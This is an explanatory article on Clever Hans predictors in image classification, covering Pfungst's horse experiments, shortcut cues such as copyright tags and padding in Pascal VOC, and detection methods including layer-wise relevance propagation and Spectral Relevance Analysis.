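# Clever Hans predictors in image classification, and how replacing image borders tests for them

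## What is a Clever Hans predictor, and why does a good test score not expose one?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a number for each kind of thing on its list, such as aeroplane, horse or boat. A Clever Hans predictor is a classifier that gets its test pictures right because of a cue that is not part of the object it is meant to recognise. The cue might be a photographer's copyright tag, or the padding that a program adds to make an oblong picture square. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that a horse classifier used the tag and an aeroplane classifier used the padding. The border replacement test checks for cues at the edge of a picture. The tester keeps the centre, replaces the border and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The reasoning behind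 the test comes from experiments on a horse more than a century ago.

### The horse and the questioner

Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to German crowds in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and the calendar by tapping a hoof, and a commission of thirteen people found no trickery in September 1904. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained that the horse was watching the questioner. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question, and when the taps reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up by a tiny amount. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

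Pfungst worked this out by changing what the questioner knew, or what the horse could see, while keeping the task the same. He showed Hans cards with numerals. Hans tapped the right number in 8 percent of 49 trials when none of the people present could see the card, and in 98 percent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. Pfungst also tested addition, which a horse that could add would do equally well whether or not anyone else knew the answer. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. Pfungst immediately repeated each sum with both men knowing the answer, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

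Pfungst next tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when the questioner was out of view and 89 percent of 56 when he could see the questioner. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Smaller blinders had misled earlier observers. In 39 of 108 trials with them, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans answered 72 percent of those correctly. Anyone who counted these doubtful trials as trials without sight would have found about half of the answers in that group right and wrongly concluded that Hans did not need to see, because the smaller blinders had only partly blocked his view.

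Finally, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. Hiding the questioner had shown that Hans needed the cue, and the false signals showed that the cue alone could set his answer, whatever the question. A tester can run both kinds of test on an image classifier by removing the copyright tag from a photograph of a horse and adding it to a photograph of a car.

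### Class scores and average precision

To build an image classifier, developers gather pictures, label each with what it shows, and divide them into a training set and a held-out test set. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels in the training set. Developers keep the test set out of training, so a classifier that had only memorised its training pictures would do badly on it.

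The class score is the number a classifier outputs for one class, before a cut-off turns it into a yes or no. Lapuschkin and colleagues took their horse and aeroplane pictures from the Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, a competition with a separate yes-or-no question for each of twenty kinds of object. According to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the competition, entrants submitted a confidence level for every picture and class, with larger values for greater confidence that the picture contained the object.

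Such numbers make it possible to rank the pictures, and average precision (AP) measures how good the ranking is. Sort the pictures from the highest class score to the lowest. Each time a real aeroplane comes up, note what share of the pictures so far are aeroplanes. AP is the mean of those shares, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Here are five pictures, two of which show aeroplanes:

| Rank | Picture | Aeroplane score | Share of aeroplanes so far |
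|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aeroplane | 0.9 | 1/1 |
| 2 | bird | 0.7 | |
| 3 | aeroplane | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| 4 | boat | 0.3 | |
| 5 | horse | 0.1 | |

The mean of 1 and 2/3 is 0.83, so the AP is 83 percent. In general, if P pictures show the object, at ranks r₁, r₂, … r_P, then AP = (1/P) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + P/r_P). Benchmarks use slightly different versions of the formula. AP depends only on the order of the pictures. If the bird had scored 0.5, below both aeroplanes, the AP would be 100 percent. Halving all five scores would leave it at 83 percent, so a class score can fall a long way without changing the AP.

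### Why the held-out test misses the fault

A held-out test catches memorising but not reliance on a cue that runs through the whole collection. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe the usual method as assuming that the test and training pictures come from the same distribution. In practice, they often come from the same websites and the same processing script. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), which repeated the horse experiment on another network, notes that the artefact was present in the training, validation and test data.

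An invented example shows how well a Clever Hans predictor can score on a test. A collection holds 2,000 pictures, 200 with aeroplanes and 1,800 without. Of the aeroplane pictures, 180 come from an agency that puts a thin white frame around every picture it sells. None of the others has a frame. A developer shuffles the collection and splits it in half. Each half then holds about 100 aeroplane pictures, about 90 of them framed, and about 900 unframed pictures without aeroplanes.

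A rule could ignore wings and engines and give a score of 1 to any picture with a white frame and 0 to the rest. On the held-out half, it classifies 90 aeroplanes and 900 other pictures correctly, or 990 out of 1,000. The framed aeroplanes fill the first 90 places in the ranking, so the AP is above 90 percent however the ties below them are broken. A different rule that recognised wings and a tail on 90 of the 100 aeroplanes, and never mistook anything else for one, would also get 990 out of 1,000, so the developer couldn't tell the two rules apart by their test scores.

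The two rules perform differently on pictures from outside the collection. Suppose an airport's own cameras add no frames, and 1,000 of their pictures include 100 aeroplanes. The wing rule does as well as before. The frame rule gives 0 to every picture, so it misses every aeroplane, and its AP falls to about 10 percent, roughly what a random order would give. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, because "no" is the right answer for 900 of the pictures. Accuracy overstates how good a rule is when the object is rare. If a car dealer then frames his photographs in white, the frame rule labels every car an aeroplane. Testing on 100,000 pictures from the original collection would have measured the 99 percent score more exactly, but it would not have shown the developer how the rule handles aeroplanes without frames.

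Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that such predictors do well on their own test sets but "will certainly fail if deployed to the real-world". "Certainly" is too strong, because the frame rule works for as long as the agency keeps supplying the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues write only that failure is likely, which fits the argument better, since the outcome depends on whether the cue and the object still appear together in the new pictures.

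Training can produce a classifier that relies on a white frame even when the aeroplane is there to learn from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons. A label names the object but doesn't indicate which pixels show it. Training rewards low error however the classifier achieves it, and tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn. A cue can also be less noisy than the object. Aeroplanes appear from many angles and at many sizes, while a white frame always looks the same.

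### Object, context and artefact

A frame of this kind is a shortcut cue, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the dataset but need not do so elsewhere. Shortcut cues have different sources, and people who write about Clever Hans predictors often don't distinguish between them. In a photograph of an aeroplane, the object is the part showing the fuselage, wings and tail. The sky behind it is natural context, since it was in the scene and aeroplanes spend much of their time there. A watermark or a band of padding is an artefact, a shortcut cue that was not in the scene and that people introduced when collecting or processing the pictures.

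The survey makes the same distinction according to where the correlation comes from. Waterbirds appear near water more often than landbirds do, in the world as well as in the dataset, and the survey calls this kind of correlation world-induced. If a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures and on none of the landbird pictures, the correlation is sampling-induced, because it comes only from how someone gathered the data. The survey counts both as spurious. Its formal definition specifies a task and the set of input features that count as relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious, even a perfect one. A model that bases its decision on such a correlation has taken a shortcut, which the survey also calls "Clever Hans behaviour".

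Some cues are hard to classify as either artefacts or real parts of the scene. Bell and Wang describe a study of a pneumonia detector that had learned to pick out a metal token which technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays. The token was physically in front of the machine, as the sky is in front of a camera, but it was there only because of how hospitals take X-rays, so it counts as an artefact. The aeroplane padding is also an artefact, but it looks like sky because it was mostly plain blue.

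Training does not distinguish wanted cues from unwanted ones. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network trained to separate horse pictures from a general collection. Its heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output, highlighted watermarks as well as the bars and fences around the horses. Both helped the network pick out horse pictures during training, and nothing in the data marked either as unwanted.

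### Is it a fault to use context?

Few people would defend a classifier that depends on a watermark. More would defend one that gets aeroplanes right only because of the sky, though it also fits the definition of a Clever Hans predictor.

Samek and Müller count reliance on context as Clever Hans behaviour too. They list boats recognised by water and trains recognised by rails alongside the copyright tag and the padding, and point out that a sailing boat may be on a trailer rather than in the water. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) sorts 124 spurious correlations found in models that handle both pictures and text, and also includes a category for background context. In one example, a model takes a person to be wet because there is a lake nearby.

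In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that not every regular pairing of object and background is spurious. People use surroundings to identify things that are small, blurred or half hidden, and some backgrounds are informative. A fungus species, for example, may grow only in certain habitats. They also cite earlier work in which a classifier trained on backgrounds alone correctly classified nearly 75 percent of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong.

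Their own experiments offer some support for both sides. They used a detector to find the likely object, cropped each picture to it, and compared accuracy on the crops with accuracy on whole pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, cropping out the background lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model trained to match pictures with text, from 82.12 to 77.15 percent. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, cropping raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a conventional classifier, from 10.36 to 29.99 percent.

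Neither figure isolates the effect of context. The detector sometimes picks the wrong object, which lowers accuracy on the crops for a reason unrelated to context, and ConvNeXt lost only 0.12 points on ImageNet from the same treatment. Cropping also enlarges the object. On ObjectNet, another set with unusual backgrounds, ConvNeXt gained 13.55 points from crops around the object and 11.83 from a plain crop to the middle of the picture, so part of the benefit may come from size. Janouskova and colleagues also combine the two predictions, using the whole-picture answer unless the crop gives a stronger one. With SigLIP2, the combination beat both the crop and the whole picture on ImageNet and ImageNet-A, which suggests that a classifier can keep using context and still cope when the context is misleading.

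Much of the disagreement is about what makes a cue bad. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The others gave four kinds of reason, often more than one per paper: the cue does not generalise to new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), it does harm (80), or a human would not use it (53). They question the habit of treating background as irrelevant by default. One ImageNet picture labelled "tench" shows an angler holding up a fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, which Bell and Wang attribute to the list of labels having no entry for "angler".

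Only some of these reasons apply to the sky behind an aeroplane. The sky is not part of the aeroplane, but people do use it to recognise one, and it will keep appearing behind aeroplanes in most photographs. A classifier that relies on sky is therefore good enough for an airline sorting its press pictures, but not for a team searching a forest for wreckage. All of the reasons apply to padding, which is irrelevant to the task, would not be used by a person, and changes as soon as another program prepares the pictures.

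## How did a copyright tag come to stand for a horse?

The copyright tag on the horse pictures is as clear an artefact as the padding, yet it went unreported for almost a decade. The organisers of the Pascal VOC challenge used a program to collect photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Samek and Müller note that the horse pictures in particular often had a watermark. In the 2007 edition, about a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, at the bottom or bottom left, and the tagged pictures come from one horse-themed online archive. The whole collection has 9,963 photographs, and people rarely look through that many one by one.

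*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first showed that a classifier was using the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues, largely the same group, added tests in 2019. Both papers compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns a picture into a very long list of measurements and uses the labels only in the last step.

### The Fisher vector classifier

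The program first shrinks the picture until its sides are at most 480 pixels long and removes the colour. It then covers the picture with a dense grid of small overlapping patches in four sizes. It describes each patch with a local descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that record the directions of the edges in it. A standard compression step reduces the 128 numbers to 80.

Next comes a mixture model, which sorts the patches by type. The researchers fit 256 bell-shaped clusters to the descriptors from all the training pictures, so that each cluster stands for one common kind of patch. A cluster has a weight w (how common it is), a mean m (the typical patch) and a spread s. For a descriptor l, the model works out γ, the degree to which the patch belongs to the cluster, and then three quantities:

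| Quantity | What its average over many patches records |
|---|---|
| (γ − w) / √w | whether this kind of patch is more common here than in the training pictures |
| γ(l − m) / (s√w) | how the patches differ from the typical one |
| γ((l − m)²/s² − 1) / √(2w) | whether they vary more or less than usual |

For each cluster, the top row gives one number and the other two rows give 80 each, so 256 clusters produce 256 × 161 = 41,216 numbers. Their averages over all the patches form the Fisher vector.

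The program computes eight of these vectors: one for the whole picture, one for each of three horizontal strips, and one for each quarter. It joins them end to end into a list of 329,728 numbers, replaces each number with its square root, keeping the sign, and rescales the list to a fixed length. Taking square roots reduces the ratio between large and small values (0.25 and 0.01 become 0.5 and 0.1, so the ratio falls from 25 to 5), which probably helps a cue as small as a tag influence the result.

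The researchers first used the labels at this stage, to train twenty linear classifiers, one for each class, on the 2007 training and validation pictures. Each classifier multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the horse classifier's total is above zero, its answer is "horse".

Dividing the picture into areas favours cues with a fixed position. Each area has its own entries in the list, with their own weights, so the same lettering can count heavily in the bottom left quarter and not at all in the top right. A tag that is always in the bottom left corner always changes the same entries, and training can give those entries large weights. A horse may stand anywhere, so its patches are spread over the entries for several areas. Averaging within each area increases the tag's advantage, because a tag that covers 1 percent of the picture supplies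 about 1 percent of the patches for the whole picture but about 4 percent of those for its quarter.

Lapuschkin and colleagues name the division as one likely cause of the fault. They also point out that it considerably improves the test scores of classifiers of this type, which is why developers use it. Training the same classifier without the division would directly test their explanation.

### Similar scores, different evidence

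The neural network had already learned to sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes before the researchers trained it further on VOC pictures. They then ran both classifiers on the 2007 test set. Here is the AP, in percent, for some of the classes:

| Class | Fisher vector | Neural network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.32 |
| aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 9.00 |
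| sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| mean of all 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

Anyone using these figures to look for a fault in the Fisher vector classifier would start with birds and sheep and check horses close to last. Horses are one of its best classes, and its score there nearly matches that of a network that is far better overall.

For one tagged photograph, the network's heatmap was strongest on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector heatmap had almost all its relevance in the bottom left corner. The researchers noticed the tag only when they inspected that corner closely.

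The tag can't account for the whole AP of 80.45 percent, though, so the classifier must also have used other cues. A classifier that responded only to the tag would rank the tagged fifth of the horses first and leave the rest in random order. If one test picture in twenty showed a horse, such a classifier would have an AP of about 27 percent. Many of the untagged pictures show riding competitions, and in those the heatmaps were strong on the hurdles, with relatively little relevance on the horses. The classifier therefore relied on an artefact in some pictures and on natural context in others.

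### Taking the tag out and putting it in

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures to test whether the classifier used what its heatmaps indicated. In the removal test, they edited the tag out of a photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled "horse", and the classifier no longer labelled it "horse". The relevance in the corner vanished while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same, so the patches showing the animal contributed no more than before, which was too little to bring the score above zero. (Bach and colleagues had described the heatmap as changing completely.) The same kind of edit left the neural network's output virtually unchanged.

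The insertion test used a specially made picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The horse classifier correctly rejected the picture, but classified it as a horse once the copyright tag was added.

The two edits correspond to Pfungst's blinders and his false signals. The meadow weakens the second result a little. Grass is a common background for horses, so the car's horse score may already have been fairly high, and the tag may have had to raise it only slightly to change the classification. A car in a multi-storey car park would have been a harder test.

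These edits tested individual pictures. To test the whole class, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse pictures in the test set into those with the tag and those without, then compared recall, the share of horse pictures that a classifier labels as horses. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on the tagged pictures, while the neural network's recall was much the same in both groups.

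Comparing tagged and untagged pictures gives weaker evidence than editing the tag, because the two groups can differ in other ways. The tagged pictures come from the same archive, whose photographers may have taken clearer pictures of horses. The network's results are evidence against this explanation, because clearer pictures should have helped the network too.

Only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles themselves, although both classifiers seemed to depend on them when the researchers grouped the pictures by whether a hurdle was present. Such a comparison can mislead because pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which makes a tall, narrow shape. The network's heatmaps were strong on the horse and the rider's knees and showed nothing on the hurdle.

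### Boats, water and a ratio for context

To measure reliance on surroundings across all twenty classes, Bach and colleagues introduced the outside-to-inside relevance ratio. The VOC pictures come with boxes drawn tightly around the objects. The ratio, μ, divides the average relevance of the pixels outside the object's box by the average relevance of those inside:

μ = [(1/|P_out|) × Σ R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) × Σ R_p]

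Here R is the relevance of a pixel, P_out is the set of pixels q outside the box, P_in is the set of pixels p inside it, and the bars mean the number of pixels in a set. A high value means the surroundings contribute a lot. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the same formula but count only pixels with positive relevance.

That change can matter a lot for a cue as small as a tag. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the horse's box covers 2,000 of them. The heatmap has 2 units of relevance spread evenly over the box, 8 units on a 200-pixel tag outside it, and none elsewhere. The 2015 version divides the 8 units by all 8,000 outside pixels and gives μ = 0.001/0.001 = 1. The 2019 version divides them by the tag's 200 pixels and gives μ = 0.04/0.001 = 40. The gap would be smaller for real Fisher vector heatmaps, which are blurrier because the method spreads a patch's relevance evenly over all its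 pixels.

The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, and its ratios for boat and aeroplane stood out. Its boat heatmaps were strongest on the water below the boat. Boats below the horizon and people standing in front of the water often received negative relevance because they hid part of it, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. When the researchers tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the classifier computed strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". The network's heatmap still followed the outline of the wreck.

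Unlike the tag, water is natural context. A classifier that responds to water will be right about most boats but is likely to miss one in a dry dock.

The ratio does not separate context from artefacts, so water and a watermark both count as "outside". A box around an aeroplane at take-off contains a lot of sky, as Bach and colleagues point out, and the ratio counts that sky as part of the object. Averaging over a class can also hide a cue that only some pictures have. Bach and colleagues list boat, aeroplane and several kinds of furniture and indoor objects as classes with especially high ratios, but not horse, probably because four in five horse pictures have no tag.

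A low ratio also does not mean that a classifier has learned what the object looks like. Sheep had a low ratio because the Fisher vector classifier used the texture of the wool, which is inside the box, but not the animal's shape. Its AP for sheep was under 50 percent.

### Why did the neural network not use the tag?

Bach and colleagues concluded in 2015 that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. That conclusion was too general, because in 2019 the group found that the network they had studied was using the padding in aeroplane pictures. The network still seems to have been unaffected by the copyright tag on horse pictures, and the two papers offer several reasons for this.

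The main reason the network relied less on the tag is its earlier training on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied than VOC 2007. Many ImageNet classes overlap with the VOC classes, including "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse). Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the network already had features that responded to animals and not to tags, so the further training mostly had to regroup them under new labels. The Fisher vector classifier had only the small VOC collection to learn from, and it also divided images into areas. Bach and colleagues add that a network that recognises objects well needs other cues less, and that learning many classes together favours features of natural objects over features such as copyright text.

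All of this is plausible, but the two classifiers also differed in other ways. The Fisher vector classifier received pictures up to 480 pixels wide. The network received 227-pixel squares cut from pictures that the researchers had shrunk to 256 pixels, so small lettering was much harder to make out. Half of its training pictures were mirror images, in which a tag at the bottom left appears backwards at the bottom right. The network also trained on the 2012 edition of VOC, whereas the figure of one in five comes from the 2007 pictures. Any of these differences could have weakened the link between tag and label.

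*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a different result for a different network, VGG16, a widely used image network that the researchers trained on the VOC 2007 pictures. To test how stable its heatmaps were, they repeatedly switched off random parts of the network and made a heatmap each time. For each pixel, they took the 5th percentile, the value that 95 percent of the heatmaps exceed. If that value is positive, the pixel supports "horse" in nearly every variant of the network. The tag had high relevance even in the heatmap made from these cautious values. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up, reports the same for two horse pictures.

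So a deep network can learn to respond to the horse tag. It is less clear how much VGG16 depended on it, because the evidence is heatmaps for a few example pictures. The colours in each heatmap are scaled to its strongest pixel, so "high" means high compared with the rest of that picture. Neither paper reports editing out the tag, and VGG16 might have recognised those horses without it. The 2020 paper gives the network's test accuracy as 91.6 percent over all the classes, which is not comparable with an AP for horses.

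Comparing the two networks doesn't reveal what protected the first one either, because they differed in design, training pictures and how pictures were made square. Pretraining is the obvious possible explanation, but the 2020 paper leaves its role unclear. It states that its network for detecting cancer began with ImageNet weights. For the horse network, it mentions only that the researchers cut the output layer from 1,000 classes to 20, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they started with an ImageNet network. Training VGG16 on the 2007 pictures twice, once from ImageNet weights and once from scratch, and then running the removal test on both would show whether pretraining matters.

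Even if pretraining protects against the horse tag, it can teach a network to rely on other tags. Some ImageNet classes, including "carton", contain pictures with watermarks in Chinese characters. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a standard VGG16 trained on ImageNet uses those watermarks to recognise cartons. Many of the same pictures also have a web domain or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. A network is unlikely to learn from these, according to the paper, because the usual preparation crops each picture to its centre and removes the corner.

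## How are suspicious cues found before anyone knows what to look for?

The removal and insertion tests on the horse classifier were possible only because somebody had already noticed a bright corner in a heatmap. A developer with a new classifier doesn't know what to look for. The cue could be a tag, a fence, a band of padding or something nobody has thought of, and it may affect only a few pictures in one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues search for such cues in two stages. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes a heatmap for each picture. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) then groups the heatmaps for a class, so that a person can look through a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

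### Passing the score back to the pixels

A neural network computes its class scores in layers. Each unit, or neuron, adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes the result upwards. LRP works in the opposite direction. It divides the class score among the neurons that produced it, divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, and continues down to the pixels. At each step, a neuron passes its relevance back in proportion to what the neurons below contributed:

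R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, usually i's output times the connection weight. The sum in the denominator covers everything that fed into j.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two input neurons. One responds to the border of the picture and contributed 3, and the other responds to the object and contributed 1. The total contribution is 4, so the border neuron receives 3/4 of the relevance, or 6, and the object neuron receives 1/4, or 2. If the object neuron also feeds another neuron and receives 5 from it, its total relevance is 7.

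LRP keeps the total relevance the same at every layer, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the class score, Σ R_p = f(x). Adding up the scores within a region gives that region's contribution. If the class score is 8 and the border pixels' scores add up to 6, LRP attributes three quarters of the class score to the border.

Negative contributions make the sharing less straightforward. Suppose a third input responds to a tree, which counts against "aeroplane", and contributed −3. The contributions now add up to only 1, and the plain rule gives shares three times as large as the relevance being divided. LRP therefore comes in several versions that treat positive and negative contributions separately. Two of them have settings called α and β:

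| Rule | Border (contributed 3) | Object (1) | Tree (−3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain proportional rule | 24 | 8 | −24 | 8 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 12 | 4 | −8 | 8 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 for the network they trained on the VOC pictures, and α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions, for networks that play video games. All three rules satisfy the sum rule and rank the border above the object, but the amounts they assign differ a lot. A heatmap is therefore one way of accounting for a score, and the sum rule alone doesn't determine which is right.

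Older heatmap methods use gradients, which measure the class score's sensitivity to small changes in each pixel. Take a toy classifier whose horse score is 5 × tag + 2 × horse, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A picture with a horse and no tag scores 2. LRP assigns all of that score to the horse, because the tag contributed nothing. The gradient is 5 for the tag and 2 for the horse, because adding a tag would raise the score most.

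Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this difference in a network that played Breakout, a game in which the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle. The gradient maps were strong around the ball, in places where its presence would have changed the network's output the most. The LRP heatmaps focused much more sharply on the ball itself. LRP is better suited to finding out what a classifier used in a given picture, although a gradient can in principle respond to a cue that the picture lacks.

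### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Each heatmap explains the score for only one picture, so inspecting them by eye is slow, and people miss things. SpRAy revealed that the network used the padding in some aeroplane pictures, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had not noticed when they inspected heatmaps for all twenty VOC classes by eye.

SpRAy begins with LRP heatmaps for all the test pictures of one class. It lays a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each heatmap and adds up the relevance in each cell. This step, called pooling, turns every heatmap into a list of 400 numbers, whatever the shape of the original picture. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave much the same results.

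Next, the program builds a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each heatmap to the k others whose lists are closest to its own. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of pictures, so a class with 200 pictures has a k of about 5. A table W records the links, with a 1 where either heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. A second table, D, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W.

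The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups there are. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of numbers v, not all zero, satisfies Lv = λv. Here v holds one value for each heatmap, and Lv gives, for each heatmap, the sum of the differences between its value and those of its neighbours. If the heatmaps form groups with no links between them, and all heatmaps in a group have the same value, then every difference is 0 and Lv = 0. Each group therefore adds one eigenvalue of 0.

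Suppose, for example, that k is 2 and there are six heatmaps, three bright in the bottom left corner and three bright on the animal. The two nearest neighbours of each heatmap are the others of its kind, so the graph consists of two separate triangles. For one triangle, the rows of L are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Multiplying L by (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), so 0 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (3, −3, 0), and by (1, 0, −1) gives (3, 0, −3), so 3 is an eigenvalue twice. The two triangles together have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. The eigengap is the jump from 0 to 3, and the two zeros before it mean that there are two groups, and hence two strategies.

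Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. If one link joins the two triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, but the second is still small and the large jump still comes after it, so there are still two groups by this count. The more the groups overlap, the smaller the eigengap becomes, until the eigenvalues no longer indicate a clear number of groups.

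In practice, to compare classes of different sizes, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of L that adjusts for each heatmap's number of links. This version changes each eigenvalue of 3 in the example to 1.5. They ranked the twenty classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, because a value near 0 means that a class's heatmaps nearly separate into groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigned each heatmap to a group, and a person inspected the groups.

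### Four strategies for "horse"

For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first in this ranking and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before the next class. The eigengaps for "horse" came after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting the copyright tag in upright pictures;
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding;
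- detecting the copyright tag in wide pictures.

The tag probably appears in two clusters because the program fits every heatmap to the same square grid, so the tag covers different cells in an upright picture than in a wide one. The four clusters contain three kinds of evidence, and a person has to recognize that two of them show the same tag.

When run on the photographs themselves, the analysis arranged them by scene and colour. The largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The neural network's heatmaps for "horse" also formed a single group. The separate clusters therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures. The tag covers too few pixels to have much effect on the similarity between two photographs, but it can be the brightest part of a heatmap.

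The horse result tests the method more than it reveals something new, because the group had known about the tag since 2015. The aeroplane padding is better evidence that SpRAy can find a cue nobody suspects. SpRAy outputs clusters of heatmaps, and people decided that one of the clusters was about hurdles, so Lapuschkin and colleagues overstate what the program does when they write that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction".

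### Searching a thousand classes

A person can examine the eigenvalues of each class when there are twenty, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training pictures in each. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019) introduced a cluster separability score, τ, to decide which classes a person should look at first. The analysis used full-size VGG16 heatmaps (224 by 224 pixels) and linked each heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours.

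The score compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them. Suppose four heatmaps lie on a line at positions 0, 2, 10 and 12, and the program divides them into {0, 2} and {10, 12}. The cluster centres are 1 and 11, and the overall mean is 6, so the squared distances from the centres to the mean add up to 25 + 25 = 50. Each heatmap is 1 away from its own centre, so the squared distances inside the clusters add up to 4, and the score is 50/4 = 12.5. With positions 0, 4, 6 and 10, the score is 18/16, or about 1.1. For real classes, the program first finds the direction in which this ratio is largest. It does this for every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and averages the results.

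"Laptop" had the highest score, 4.77, followed by "stethoscope" with 1.28, and "sliding door" was last with 0.41. The laptop score came from a cluster of computer-drawn laptops, all in the same pose. Anders and colleagues treat them as a probable artefact, but the lid is part of a laptop, so this isn't a clear case of a Clever Hans predictor. Further down the list, they found a watermark on garbage trucks, mannequin heads under stoles, and several kinds of frame and border.

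To check the ranking, the researchers looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged for themselves whether each contained a likely shortcut cue. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of such a cue. Among the others, the order was essentially random, and they occasionally found cues even in the bottom 20. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a low score doesn't mean the class is free of shortcut cues.

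A cluster also doesn't show how much a classifier depends on the cue. Some pictures in the class "jigsaw puzzle" are ordinary photographs with a puzzle pattern apparently pasted on top. SpRAy found three versions of the pattern, and all three looked like strong candidates in the heatmaps. When Anders and colleagues removed each version from 44 pictures, the predicted probability of "jigsaw puzzle" fell by about 92 percentage points for one, 93 for another and only 1.5 for the third. When they added the patterns to 2,000 pictures from other classes, the probability rose by 84, 95 and 1.6 points respectively.

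### Tests with planted cues

Nobody has a full list of the cues that a search of ImageNet should find. In an expanded version of the paper, Anders and colleagues therefore planted their own cues in MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits. In each of ten copies of MNIST, they coloured 20 percent of the examples of one digit and trained a network on that copy. To test whether a network had learned the colour, they coloured every digit in the validation set. A network that labelled every coloured digit "3" would get only about a tenth of them right, compared with 98 to 99 percent of uncoloured digits.

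SpRAy clearly separated coloured from white examples for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and the networks for those digits got fewer than 30 percent of the coloured validation digits right. The separability score was low for 2 and 4, whose networks seemed to have learned little or nothing about the colour. SpRAy clearly missed the cue for 8, where the score was close to 0 even though the network often labelled coloured digits "8". The score for 1 was high, although colouring the digits confused that network comparatively little. SpRAy therefore found most of the cues that the networks had learned, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew that there was one cue and asked for two clusters.

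Anders and colleagues also compared a planted shortcut with a backdoor, in which an attacker adds a mark to training pictures and changes their labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a patch of 3 by 3 pixels as the mark. For the backdoor, they put the patch on 10 percent of all the pictures and labelled them "airplane". For the shortcut, they put it on 25 percent of the pictures that really showed aeroplanes. They then applied an existing method for finding unusual activity inside the network.

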